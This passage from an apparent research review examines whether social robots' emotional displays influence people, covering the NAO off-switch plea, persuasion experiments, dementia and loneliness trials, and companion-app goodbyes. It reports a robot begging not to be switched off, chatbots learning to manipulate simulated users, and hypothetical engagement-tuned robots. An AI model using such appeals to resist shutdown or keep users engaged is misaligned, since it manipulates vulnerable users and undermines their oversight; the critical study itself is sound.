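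Groups may also react to a robot's mood. In *Co-Designing with a Social Robot Facilitator* (de Rooij, van den Broek and colleagues, 2023), a robot led design sessions while showing a positive, neutral or negative mood throughout. People saw the robot as more positive when it showed the positive mood, and groups that saw it as more positive cooperated more and had less conflict. Rogel and colleagues describe a later study by de Rooij and co-authors with a similar pattern for collaboration, satisfaction and performance.

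The first half of that chain is well supported because the researchers chose which mood each group saw. However, they could not control how positive the robot seemed to each person. People who are enjoying a session may rate everything more favorably, including the robot, so the link between seeing the robot as cheerful and cooperating well could run in either direction.

In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025) used NAO to build a simple version of a companion robot that adapts its expressions to the user's mood. The robot interviewed 42 university students about their study habits for 15 to 20 minutes. Software transcribed each answer, translated it into English and searched the words for emotion. The robot then spoke one of eight prepared versions of its next line, with matching eye lights, such as yellow for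 joy and blue for sadness. A control group heard neutral lines from a robot with its eye lights off.

Students rated the adaptive robot much higher for emotional responsiveness, at 29.1 points compared with 22.3. The effect size, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is about 1.2, which is very large. For understanding and trust, it is about 0.8. But three people who scored the transcripts found that the students' own answers were not more emotional or more personal overall, so there is little sign that the students caught feelings from the robot.

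These figures need some caution. The researchers dropped eight of the 27 conversations with the adaptive robot, five for technical faults and three because it had misread the student's emotions too often, but kept all 15 from the control group. The results therefore describe the adaptive robot only when it worked reasonably well. Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. The paper reports that students attributed more intentions to the adaptive robot (t = 1.16, p = 0.048), but a t of that size in a sample of 34 gives a p of about 0.25, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The difference in emotional responsiveness is still significant when checked the same way.

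If a robot's mood can spread to people at all, they probably do not need to read it accurately, and a rough sense of whether the robot seems happy might be enough. In the Reachy Mini study, viewers often chose the wrong emotion but were better at judging whether it was pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or intense. They also rated the robot as warmer and more sociable when its expression was positive.

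### What people do when a robot pleads

In the best-known experiment on robots and guilt, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) told participants that they were helping to test an algorithm. Each person spent about ten minutes with the robot NAO, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice over a loudspeaker then said they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of the participants, NAO cried out "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

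Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, though given the sample size it could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 42. The plea also delayed the people who did switch the robot off. They waited 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 without the plea, an effect size of roughly 0.7. Waits after the plea varied so widely that a few very long ones must have raised the average.

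The plea combined a refusal, a request and a statement of fear, so the experiment cannot show how much the fear contributed. An extra group that heard NAO say calmly that it preferred to stay on would have been useful. Some participants explained that they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next, worried about pressing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice.

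Horstmann and colleagues also varied how NAO behaved in the ten minutes before the plea. With some people it joked, talked about its birthday and said it looked forward to seeing them again, while with others it stuck to the task and recorded their answers. This made no significant difference to whether people switched the robot off. People hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds, when a businesslike robot suddenly pleaded for itself, compared with 6.2 seconds for a chatty one. The researchers suspect that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed. If they are right, hesitation time is a poor measure of sympathy because some of it reflects puzzlement.

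People liked the chatty robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stressed after the decision. This effect through liking was small, at 0.08 points on a four-point anxiety scale. Attitudes towards robots mattered more. The plea clearly lengthened hesitation among people with few negative feelings about robots but had no detectable effect on the most negative people. Buyers of companion robots presumably mostly have few negative feelings about robots, so a sample that includes sceptics may understate how customers would react.

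People can also follow an instruction despite feeling sympathy for a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bartneck and co-authors in which participants had to give a robot electric shocks when it made mistakes. All of them went up to the maximum voltage, although they showed compassion for the robot. A robot's sad face may be more effective at home than in a laboratory, because nobody at home is telling the owner to leave.

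A guessing game in Toronto tested a milder appeal than pleading for survival. In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*, Saunderson and Nejat (2019) tested ten persuasive strategies by asking 200 people to estimate the number of jelly beans in a jar while two competing robots suggested different answers. U of T Engineering, the faculty's news site, reports that in the logical strategy the robot said its computer vision system could detect a certain number of beans and pointed repeatedly at the jar. In the emotional strategy, it clutched its hands to its chest and said it would be happy if the person used its guess. The emotional strategy worked slightly better, though Saunderson had expected the logical one to win.

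With ten strategies and two robots, at most about 40 people can have encountered each strategy, so a narrow lead was weak evidence. *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2022) was a follow-up with a better test, in which one robot used either the emotional or the logical strategy while the other behaved neutrally. The emotional appeal influenced people's answers significantly more than either the logical appeal or the neutral behaviour. Age and gender made no significant difference. People from business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer to the robots' suggestions than people from the life sciences and humanities, so technical training apparently did not protect people from the robots' influence.

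This is one of the clearest laboratory examples of influence that bypasses judgement. A robot's supposed happiness contains no information about the number of beans in a jar, so anyone who changed their estimate because of it did so for a reason unrelated to the question. This influence would fit Klenk's definition of manipulation as careless influence. A participant could reply that the guess didn't matter and that they deliberately chose to please a cute robot. That reply would be weaker if the stakes were higher than in a guessing game.

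Saunderson had care homes in mind. In Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, he said that staff may spend 10 to 20 minutes coaxing a resident who refuses a meal or medication, and that robots will need to be persuasive if they take over such tasks. A robot could use the same sentence about being happy to get a resident to take their pills or a lonely customer to pay for an upgrade. Saunderson later co-wrote a framework with Babel and colleagues on robots' claims to humanity, and his own robot's appeal falls close to the framework's most deceptive level.

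Children followed a robot's emotions far more consistently. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025) had 22 children aged 6 to 11, all from one Paris school, design a necklace with QTRobot, a 63-centimetre humanoid with a face on a screen. A child picked a bead and showed it to the robot, which looked happy or sad but didn't speak. The child could then keep the bead or swap it. Each child did this 12 times.

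In 241 of 264 turns, the children did what the robot's expression suggested. This total slightly overstates the robot's influence, since a child who ignored it and kept every bead would still have matched all the happy responses. Comparing the two expressions gives a better measure. Children swapped the bead in 124 of 132 turns when the robot looked sad and in 15 of 132 when it looked happy. Even when the robot frowned without moving its body, they swapped the bead in 41 of 44 turns.

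A hidden operator triggered the robot's expressions, which had nothing to do with the beads a child chose. Every child saw the same number of happy and sad responses in a partly random order. The children explained these responses by assuming that the robot preferred certain beads, and then acted on that assumption. The owner at the door may similarly assume that the robot looks sad because it will miss them.

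The researchers set up the game as a joint task in which the robot's expression was the only feedback, so the children may have taken a frown as a signal to swap beads without feeling sorry for the robot. Zibetti and colleagues call their study a pilot, and it had no neutral robot to show how often children swap beads without prompting. It also had no robot that displayed a red or green light, which would have shown whether the emotion added anything.

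Zibetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Kühnlenz and co-authors in which an expressive robot head made adults more helpful towards it, and another in which a robot's displays of distress discouraged people from giving it unethical commands.

### When emotion has no effect or backfires

Other experiments found no effect, or the opposite of what the researchers wanted. The interviews about study habits were also meant to persuade. NAO told students to sleep seven to nine hours and limit themselves to two to four cups of coffee a day, and Buracchio and colleagues measured agreement with six related statements before and after. Adapting to the students' emotions did not significantly change their views on sleep. The researchers claim an increase in agreement that moderate coffee helps performance, but report a p-value of 0.158.

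With groups of only 19 and 15, this null result is weak evidence against an effect, because a comparison of that size would miss a medium effect of 0.5 about 70% of the time. One of the students' answers does suggest an effect, since eight of the 27 who met the adaptive robot said they were willing to change how they study, compared with none of the 15 in the control group. The researchers did not follow up to see whether any of them did.

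Alam, Johnston and colleagues tested combinations of emotion and logic in a robot's appeals. When the robot used emotion to influence people's attitudes, the appeals backfired significantly, shifting attitudes in the opposite direction to the one intended. In a cooperative game by Becker and co-authors, which Zibetti and colleagues cite, people trusted and cooperated with an emotional robot less than a neutral one. Cramer and co-authors found that an emotional response that seems wrong for the situation spoils the interaction.

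A stronger emotional display isn't necessarily more effective. Zibetti and colleagues expected children to follow QTRobot more often when it used its face and body together. The children followed it in 79 of 88 turns when it used both, and in 81 of 88 when it used either alone. Compliance with either alone was already 92%, which left little room for an increase.

These failures are reassuring about a robot that shows everyone the same expression, because its maker would annoy some customers while moving others. They are less reassuring about a robot that singles out the people it affects most, as in the invented goodbye example. Most experiments compare averages, which can hide strong reactions in a small group. If 2% of people are highly susceptible, a group of 19 has roughly a two in three chance of including none of them, but a company with thousands of robots would have some among its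 customers.

### Whether people notice the influence

People usually notice the robot's emotional display. Students in the NAO interviews commented on its coloured eyes and how its gaze followed them. Saunderson heard participants say "ooh" and "aww" when the robot clutched its chest. Some participants who left NAO on after it pleaded not to be switched off could say exactly why. This kind of influence is not covert in the ordinary sense, because the person knows what moved them.

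Xu's players could tell which mood the robot was in, but people can recognise that a robot is cheerful without realising that their own mood has risen. The easiest way to test whether participants notice the effect would be to ask them how much the robot had affected them and compare their answers with the measured change. Buracchio and colleagues asked students whether they planned to change their habits, but the answers don't show how much students thought a blue light had contributed to any plan to sleep more.

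In *Effective persuasion strategies for socially assistive robots*, Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues experimented with robots meant for therapy and care. They compared how different strategies affected an exercise that participants could continue for as long as they liked. Displays of goodwill and of similarity to the participant made the robot significantly more persuasive, as measured by what people did, but had no effect on the subjective measures. A company that relied on customer surveys to check whether its robot was influencing people would miss an effect like this one.

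That doesn't prove that the participants were unaware. They may have noticed the robot's friendliness without thinking it deserved a higher mark, or the questionnaires may have asked about something else. But behaviour and self-report can diverge, so a study that uses only questionnaires could miss an effect that timing participants' behaviour would reveal.

Some social reactions also begin before a person has time to think. Rogel and colleagues describe a test by Erel and co-authors in which people sorted words and robot movements as quickly as possible. Participants were slower when the direction of a movement clashed with its social meaning, which shows that they read the movement as a social signal even though doing so interfered with the task.

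### Telling people that it is only a machine

Makers could respond by having the robot say that it has no feelings. A proper test would give two groups the same expressive robot, plainly tell only one group that it feels nothing, and compare how attached people become and how often they do what it asks. Neither the off-switch experiment nor the necklace game included a group that was told this, but both offer some clues.

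Participants in the off-switch experiment had plenty of reminders that NAO was a machine. The experimenter had shown them the power button, explained how to use it and said that the session was a test of an algorithm. Those who met the businesslike NAO had also listened to ten minutes of phrases such as "Your answer has been recorded." NAO's emotional plea still worked on some participants, and the number who gave in did not differ significantly between the chatty and businesslike versions. People who met the businesslike one hesitated longest. An explicit statement that the robot is a machine might do better, though the robot's later behaviour could weaken its effect.

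The jelly-bean game offers weaker evidence in the other direction. The logical appeal, which mentioned a computer vision system, persuaded people less than the emotional one. Babel and colleagues interpret the logical appeal as a reminder that the robot is a machine, which suggests that such a reminder may reduce influence. But the two appeals also differed in their arguments and gestures, so the difference in persuasion cannot be attributed to the reminder alone.

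Babel and colleagues want most robots to be open about being machines, but they admit that this may make the robots less useful as tutors or companions. They write that some research casts doubt on whether a robot that keeps denying it has a mind can do those jobs. A company that earns money from engagement has a reason to keep the disclosure brief if it weakens the robot's appeal. If the appeal is unaffected, the company loses little revenue by disclosing, but the disclosure offers users little protection.

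The question is more urgent for children. According to Zibetti and colleagues, children between 2 and 12 readily attribute thoughts and emotions to humanlike robots and follow a robot's suggestions more attentively than adults do. Babel and colleagues use the term "Santa Claus AI" for the resulting dilemma of when and how to tell a child that the friendly machine is not a person. Researchers could easily adapt the necklace game by telling half the children that QTRobot feels nothing and that a computer picks its expressions at random. If those children still swapped beads after the robot frowned, disclosure would be a poor safeguard for their age group.

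The exact wording would also matter. Rogel and colleagues cite work by Fujii and co-authors in which the instructions people received changed how readable they found the emotions on an android's face. Telling a child that a robot "is a computer" may have a different effect from telling them that it "can't be sad".

### The same face on a screen

A companion robot costs far more than an app, and buyers pay partly for its physical presence. A body plausibly also makes emotional expressions more powerful. Rogel and colleagues cite a finding by Laban and co-authors that whether an artificial agent has a body affects how much people tell it about themselves and how they see it socially. This matters for manipulation even if the body has no direct effect on mood, because a robot that collects more private details about users has more information it could use to influence them.

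The evidence for influence on behaviour is less clear. Buracchio and colleagues contrast their null result with earlier studies in which emotional persuasion worked for digital agents without a body, and suggest that people may process robots differently. A study of 34 students is weak evidence for this. The studies also differed in topic, language and technology, any of which could explain the different results.

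QTRobot allows a rough comparison between on-screen and physical expression because its face is a screen and motors move its arms and head. Children were just as likely to follow the screen face alone as the moving body alone, so the motors added nothing measurable for a simple signal like approval or disappointment. But the screen was part of a robot across the table from the child, and a tablet showing the same face might have had less authority.

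A fair test would keep the face, voice, script and timing identical and change only whether the agent is in the room or on a display. It should also include touch, which the UWORLD U1's skin can sense but a screen cannot offer. Until someone runs that comparison with a modern companion robot, it would be unwise to assume either that findings from chatbots carry over in full or that a silicone face strengthens the effects. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate simulated users through text alone, so a system does not need a body to learn manipulation.

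### What a few minutes in a laboratory leave out

Most participants had little time to get used to the robot. They interacted with it for about ten minutes in the off-switch experiment and at most twenty in the study-habits interview. Novelty could exaggerate the results, because a talking robot is more exciting at the first meeting than after hundreds. Short sessions could also hide effects that need a shared history, such as guilt about leaving a companion that remembers your birthday. Researchers can follow people for longer through home trials, interviews with older adults and studies of companion apps, but with less control over what participants experience.

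People hidden in another room often ran the robots, a method researchers call Wizard of Oz. In the off-switch experiment, the experimenter listened to each participant and picked NAO's next line from a script. In the necklace game, an operator waited until the child was ready before triggering the smile or frown. This method shows how people respond to a robot with good timing, but not that software can manage the timing by itself. Buracchio and colleagues used automatic emotion recognition and lost several conversations because of its errors. They had also tried having a language model write NAO's lines live, but gave up because replies took more than ten seconds and often changed the meaning of the question. The faster facial control in Emo-H2A suggests that such delays will not last.

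The samples are narrow. Students made up 96.5% of the off-switch participants, whose average age was under 23, and the interviews about study habits also used students. The groups of most concern are lonely people, people with dementia and buyers of expensive companion robots, who are hard to find on a campus. Students who meet a robot for money or course credit have also chosen to take part and can go home afterwards.

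Much of the evidence on feelings comes from questionnaires. Participants can guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want, so Buracchio and colleagues mixed in questions on unrelated subjects. They also offered each student a drink at the end to see whether the advice about caffeine had any effect. More students took caffeine after the adaptive robot (54%) than after the neutral one (27%), but the difference was not significant. The drink was a poor test because the robot had approved of moderate coffee drinking, so a student could have one cup and still follow its advice.

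The biggest gap is that these robots did not learn from users how to influence them. In the off-switch experiment, the interviews and the necklace game, researchers decided beforehand what the robot could say or show. NAO did not learn that fear works better than politeness, nor did QTRobot learn which child gives in to a frown. Even the adaptive NAO chose its lines by fixed rules that would not have changed with experience. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) have begun to test social robots that run on language models. Their pilot examined how such a robot tries to influence decisions and how its appearance and knowledge about itself matter. Unlike a script, a language model can vary its arguments within a conversation, but this is still different from training on what kept previous users from leaving.

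Experimenters could study covert influence safely by keeping the stakes low. One group of robots could adjust their goodbyes over several weeks to lengthen visits, while another group used the same expressions in random order. Experimenters could then compare how long people stay, how they feel afterwards and whether they can tell which robot they had. The second group would separate the effect of the expressions from the effect of learning when to use them.

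## Robots that live with people: trials, interviews and withdrawals

A robot that comforts its owner influences the owner's feelings, and most people would want it to. Researchers who place robots in care homes and private homes have mostly looked for this kind of benefit over weeks or months. Their results also give some idea of how attached people become and how they react when someone takes the robot away.

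### The seal robot and its switched-off twin

Paro is a robot seal that weighs about as much as a newborn baby. It moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and sounds like a baby harp seal. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested it on 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities, the largest Paro trial to that date. They randomly assigned each facility to one of three groups. In nine facilities, residents spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, without staff guidance. In ten others, residents had the same sessions with a Paro whose robotic features were disabled. The remaining nine continued their usual care.

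Residents looked at the working robot much more than at the toy (an effect size of 0.61) and talked to it somewhat more (0.29). Residents with the working robot showed slightly more pleasure than those receiving usual care (0.20) and, on video, slightly less agitation (0.12). But the working robot did not significantly outperform the toy on pleasure or agitation. When care staff rated agitation on a questionnaire, the three groups did not differ, although many staff left the forms incomplete.

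Paro's movements and sounds drew more attention than a soft toy did, but they did not clearly improve people's moods any more than the toy. A company that measured engagement would have called Paro a success, even though its effect on mood would have made the price hard to justify.

In week one, residents showed more pleasure with the robot than with the toy (0.59), but by week five the two no longer differed significantly. The robot's advantage over usual care also shrank, from 0.78 in week one to 0.35 in week ten. This supports the suspicion that experiments lasting a few minutes exaggerate how much a robot's emotional displays affect people.

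Moyle and colleagues also recorded more anger with Paro than under usual care in weeks one and five. Some residents were angry because the robot had interrupted them, some because other residents kept handling it, and some because a researcher had come to take it away. The anger was not directed at Paro, and a small group probably accounted for most of it, but the researchers list it as a possible adverse effect.

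### Loneliness over weeks and months

In *Wired for companionship*, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) pooled 19 studies of robots and loneliness with 1,083 older adults. Loneliness fell, with an average effect size of 0.59, which they call large. Eleven of the studies had no control group, so some participants may have become less lonely anyway, or because they were pleased that researchers were visiting. The eight studies with control groups had a larger average effect, 0.88, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be close to zero.

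Small studies with disappointing results also seem to be missing from the literature. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash detected this pattern but argue that it may not be a sign of bias, because a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. That argument is weak, since the missing studies need only have found no effect. Robots may also remind some people of what they lack. Baisch and Kolling (2026), in *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, report that longer use of Pleo, a robot dinosaur, seemed to go with lower acceptance of it, especially among lonely people. They suggest that interacting with it may have made these people more aware of being lonely. Lonely owners were the easiest to keep in the invented goodbye example, but they may be the first to lose interest in a less convincing robot.

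The pooled results give little support to the idea that better imitation of emotion brings more comfort. Humanoid robots did no better than robot pets, and recent studies found no larger benefits than older ones. These comparisons are rough, partly because voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa were counted as robots. People living in their own homes benefited less than people in nursing homes, which weakens the case for selling the robots to private buyers.

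*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a randomised trial in and around Tokyo. The trial recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone, and gave half of them a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, to use at home for four weeks. When someone spoke to the robot, it sent the message to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for it to read out. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and participants averaged about 5.5 exchanges a day with them. Family members could also send messages through the robot.

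Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the control group, on a scale from 20 to 80. The 3.1-point difference is an effect size of about 0.28, based on the spread of scores at the start. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, the benefit found in an earlier trial of Paro, because they considered that much meaningful. Well-being also improved, but depression did not change significantly. Participants saw and phoned other people about as often as before. This is some evidence that the robot did not displace human contact, although four weeks is a short time and the estimate was imprecise.

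The control group received nothing, so the robot's effect cannot be separated from that of the people writing its lines. Participants said the human operators made the conversations feel authentic. Murayama and Takase think the results probably also apply to automated robots, because people describe similar experiences with those. That is a big assumption, since the main treatment was a sympathetic person available day and night.

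Murayama and Takase suggest that the benefit was modest because Japanese people tend to suppress negative emotions such as loneliness. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, by contrast, found a stronger effect in Japan than in the United States and suggest that this is because Japanese people are more used to robots. Their Japanese result comes from a single study of six people, so it is too early to explain it by culture.

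Other recent trials are small or lack a useful comparison. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study in which 30 older people with an AI care robot improved in loneliness, isolation and depression relative to 30 without one. Psychiatric News' *Robotic pets may improve positive affect in community dwelling older adults* reports a pilot trial of robot pets at home. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, researchers in Japan compared one hour a week with the robot to three hours. They left out a group without the robot because so many studies already supported Paro, but that decision was premature given how well the switched-off version did in Australia.

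### ElliQ in New York and Hyodol in South Korea

The best-known home programme is in New York, where the State Office for the Aging gives older people ElliQ, a tabletop robot with a tablet beside it. According to The Robot Report, the agency and its partner in the programme, ElliQ's maker Intuition Robotics, announced that the robot had reduced loneliness by 95%. News outlets have repeated the figure since.

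It is hard to work out what the 95% figure means. On the scale used in the Tokyo trial, a drop from the highest possible score to the lowest is only 75%. The figure more likely means that 95% of survey respondents said they felt less lonely, in which case it matters a lot who responded. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) raises the question of what exactly the 95% means, and then lists how often people used the robot.

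The number of participants is also unclear. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) describes a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers over the previous year. A month later, Fortune (2023) reported that just over 300 people had received a robot and that the agency planned to deploy 834. ICAA's figure may include robots that were not yet in use. By March 2026, the agency had placed about 750 of roughly 900 units, according to Hoodline (2026).

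Hoodline also relays the agency's finding that active users interact with ElliQ about 37 times a day, for around 23 minutes in total, or about 37 seconds per interaction on average. "Active users" presumably excludes people who stopped using the robot. The agency and the company present heavy use as a sign of success, and it may well be one, but a robot tuned to increase engagement would produce the same numbers. A maker that wins public contracts by reporting heavy use has a reason to tune its robot that way.

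Attachment is easier to see in individual stories. Fortune interviewed a woman who had lost her husband of 65 years and seriously wondered whether she could have got through the following months without ElliQ. She said she had become very depressed, "but with her here, I have somebody to talk to." It is hard to tell comfort from emotional dependence in a case like this. ElliQ does not seem to have displaced other people in her life, because when the woman fell in her TV room, it phoned her neighbour and then her daughter. Her story does not show how hard it would be for her to give the robot up.

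Elizabeth Broadbent, a researcher involved in a survey of ElliQ users, says a large majority of respondents found that the robot reduced their loneliness and was a good companion. She told The Robot Report that the next step would be a randomised trial in which half the participants get ElliQ and half get an alternative. The Australian trial suggests that the alternative should be as similar to ElliQ as possible, perhaps the same device with its reminders and phone calls but without the friendly personality.

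In South Korea, local governments give older people who live alone a soft talking doll called Hyodol, which looks like a small child. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes an analysis of Hyodol data in which researchers sorted users into three groups by how they engaged with the doll. Loneliness and depression fell in some groups, but not by a statistically significant amount. A doll that resembles a grandchild encourages its owner to look after it, so Hyodol would be a good product for studying guilt about leaving, which loneliness scores do not measure.

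### An android's smile

Hille, Bürvenich and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Android Robots Displaying Emotion on Humans*, studied a robot much closer to the new silicone companions. It looked like a young woman and could show joy, sadness, anger and surprise. Eight people over 60 and four stakeholders with professional knowledge relevant to such robots each talked with it for about half an hour in a setting meant to resemble everyday life. The questions progressed from favourite seasons to the person's greatest fear. Two researchers sitting out of view behind the participant wrote the robot's lines and triggered its emotional expressions, while software added small movements such as breathing.

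Afterwards, most people remembered only the robot's smile. According to the paper's summary, the smile encouraged participants to speak more, but in the detailed results this is a remark by one of the stakeholders. One older participant found the robot's nodding reassuring, and another said its smile brought her joy. The researchers did not compare how long people talked with and without the smile, so the study shows how people experienced a smiling robot but not whether the smile changed what they did.

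Hille and colleagues plausibly explain why it might. They doubt that anyone thought the robot was happy. People smile to signal that they have understood, and someone who feels understood goes on talking. In this experiment, the signal was indirectly true, because a researcher was listening and made the robot smile at a suitable moment. An automatic system could learn when smiling keeps people talking, even if it didn't understand what they said. Users would have no way to notice the change, and would probably tell such a robot just as much about their greatest fear.

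In the interviews afterwards, participants and stakeholders discussed deception and manipulation. One participant wanted a guarantee that people could always tell robots from humans. A stakeholder expected many critics to accuse such a robot of lying. Two participants saw no threat of manipulation from the robot in its current form, and everyone easily recognised it as a machine. Several people wanted it to disagree with them and set boundaries, and one thought it would be a problem for people to spend all their time with something that never opposed them. Training a robot on user approval would make this hard to achieve, because such training tends to reward agreement.

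Older people also worry about more practical matters. In *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, Satake and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain and Japan what they expected from a robot that could converse freely. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, the participants valued the possible companionship but were concerned about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy and robots replacing human contact.

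### Taking the robot away

Researchers can learn how attached people are to a robot by removing it, but few have measured this well. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) came closest to doing so. Fourteen residents of retirement villages had eight short lessons on the wonders of the world from Pepper, a humanoid robot, over four weeks. For ten of them, Pepper displayed emotion in half of the lessons, speaking faster and at a higher pitch to express happiness and lowering its chin to express sadness. For the other four, Pepper stayed neutral throughout. The researchers then held a final session without the robot.

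The emotional displays made no significant difference to overall attachment, which was mostly low or medium and did not grow with time. People who had met the emotional version scored higher on one statement, "I have feelings for Pepper", but the study made so many comparisons that this result could easily be chance. Van Maris and colleagues conclude that older adults may not be distressed if such a robot breaks or goes away. They limit this conclusion to a teaching robot, and it would be unwise to extend it to one that asks about your day every evening.

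Two of the 14 participants, however, were highly attached when the researchers first asked, after four lessons of five to eight minutes, and they stayed that way. Four people said they would miss Pepper, including two who had scored low on the attachment questionnaire, so the questionnaire alone would not have identified those two. When the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception, three participants, including the two who were highly attached, agreed that Pepper had been deceptive. All three found this acceptable because they thought a more machine-like robot would have been unpleasant. These are too few cases to prove anything, but they are a reason not to assume that people who see through the display won't become attached.

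To prepare for the end of the study, the researchers gave each participant a photograph of themselves with Pepper and contact details in case they wanted to see it again. Companies often withdraw their products less gently. The American company Embodied sold Moxie, a small robot with an animated face, meant to help children practise social and emotional skills. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round failed, and that the robots would stop working because they depended on its servers. Parents had to explain this to their children, and some shared videos of children crying at the news.

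Those videos are evidence that some children were attached to Moxie, but not of how common this was, because parents whose children didn't react had little reason to film them. The videos also don't show that Moxie manipulated anyone, since children cry over lost teddy bears too. Unlike a teddy bear, however, a robot like Moxie can stop talking to many children at once because investors have backed out. Moxie's closure shows how much power a company has over users' feelings when it can switch off their companion remotely. A company could use this power deliberately, for instance by having the robot express fear of being switched off shortly before a subscription runs out.

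The large trials could have produced much better evidence on withdrawal. In Australia, researchers filmed residents again five weeks after the last session and found no lasting difference in sadness between the Paro group and usual care. By then, any distress in the first few days would have passed. The video scores also measured changes from one 15-minute period to the next, so they could have missed a resident who was low all afternoon. In Tokyo, participants received the final questionnaire when staff came to collect the robot. A second questionnaire a week later would have taken little extra effort and shown whether their loneliness returned, and whether it was worse than before.

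### People who cannot follow a disclosure

Most proposals for honest companion robots assume that the user can understand and remember a disclosure. If a care worker tells a resident with dementia that Paro is a machine, the resident may forget within days. A four-year-old might repeat that a robot has no feelings but still refuse to leave it alone in the dark.

Sharkey and Sharkey have long objected to relying on illusions with such users. Van Maris and colleagues credit them with warning that a robot's social behaviour leads people to expect more than the machine can deliver, and that taking the robot away can distress someone who has become attached to it. A related worry is that a person who believes in the robot's emotions may put its welfare before their own or other people's. Sharkey and Sharkey also acknowledge benefits. A robot may reduce contact with other people, but it can give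 an isolated person more to talk about, including with other residents.

The usual reply is that relief from distress justifies the illusion. Van Maris and colleagues call this benevolent deception, meaning deception that serves the person deceived, and compare it to a placebo. A stakeholder in the android study said that some older adults mistaking a robot for a human would be the lesser evil if the robot could at least connect them to a real person. Another stakeholder and one of the older participants saw no problem with an illusion of emotion if the user had a good experience. A third person pointed out that nobody objects to the illusions in books and films. That comparison doesn't work for the people in question, because readers know that novels are fiction.

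Relief is a serious argument for using these robots. Someone who is frightened every afternoon and calms down with a robotic seal in their lap is better off, and a correct belief about the seal would not help them. But researchers can check the facts this argument depends on, and the results are less favourable than its supporters might expect. If a switched-off Paro improves mood about as well as a working one, carers can offer much of the relief with less pretence. Some residents may think the switched-off seal is alive too, but it doesn't respond as if it cared about them.

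The illusion also needs to benefit people who cannot see through it. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review covering dementia care, describes an analysis in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro than people with severe symptoms. On that evidence, the residents least able to understand a disclosure about the robot benefit the least. In another study in the same review, however, people with severe dementia who attended group sessions led by nurses maintained their quality of life and used less psychotropic medication. The nurses may have been an important part of that treatment.

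Even where the illusion brings relief, this justifies only displays that serve the user. A robot that calms a resident and then lets her go to dinner is a fair example of benevolent deception. If the maker has tuned the same robot to keep her in the chair, the deception at least partly serves the maker, and the comparison with a placebo no longer holds. Staff can limit this risk when they decide how long a session lasts. In the Australian trial, a relative could give written consent for a resident who was unable to, and the researchers also asked each resident for verbal agreement before every session. People can refuse a seal without understanding what it is, but it is harder to refuse a robot that is kept in the bedroom and starts conversations by itself.

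Children are a different case because most of them are not in distress that needs relief. A robot can teach useful skills, as Moxie's supporters could argue it did, without suggesting that it will be sad when the lesson ends. Disclosure to parents on a child's behalf helps with privacy and cost, but it doesn't address the child's attachment, since the child may still love the robot even if the parents understand what it is.

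### What the trials could not inspect

In several of these studies, people decided what the robot said. Pepper, the android and BOCCO emo, like the laboratory robots, were not learning from their users how to influence them, so the longer trials have not tested the effects of such learning either. The UWORLD U1 is too new for a long-term study of its owners.

To study a learned system properly, researchers would need its training objective, a record of its expressions, and independent measures of how users felt before and after. The Tokyo researchers did not analyse the conversations, in order to protect participants' privacy. That was reasonable for a trial of loneliness, but without such analysis even a trial with a control group could not have detected a robot that talked people out of visiting a friend. In New York, ElliQ's maker could presumably count interactions from its own logs.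 An outsider who sees only the total cannot tell whether people speak to the robot 37 times a day because they enjoy its company or because it has learned to keep them talking.

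## Experiments and audits on AI companion apps

Companion apps, in which a language model plays a friend or partner on a phone, are easier to study than robots such as ElliQ because anyone can open an account and record how the app responds. The apps use the same kind of model as the new robots but have no body.

Companion apps also reach far more people than companion robots do. Two of the apps, Replika and Chai, have millions of active users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of these users had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

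### What apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps have a close counterpart to the robot with the sad face at the door. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research on farewells by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp. They first checked how often users say goodbye before leaving an app. The share was 11% to 20%, depending on the data set, and rose to more than half after longer conversations on some apps. De Freitas points out that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which is a tempting moment for a company that earns money from engagement to intervene.

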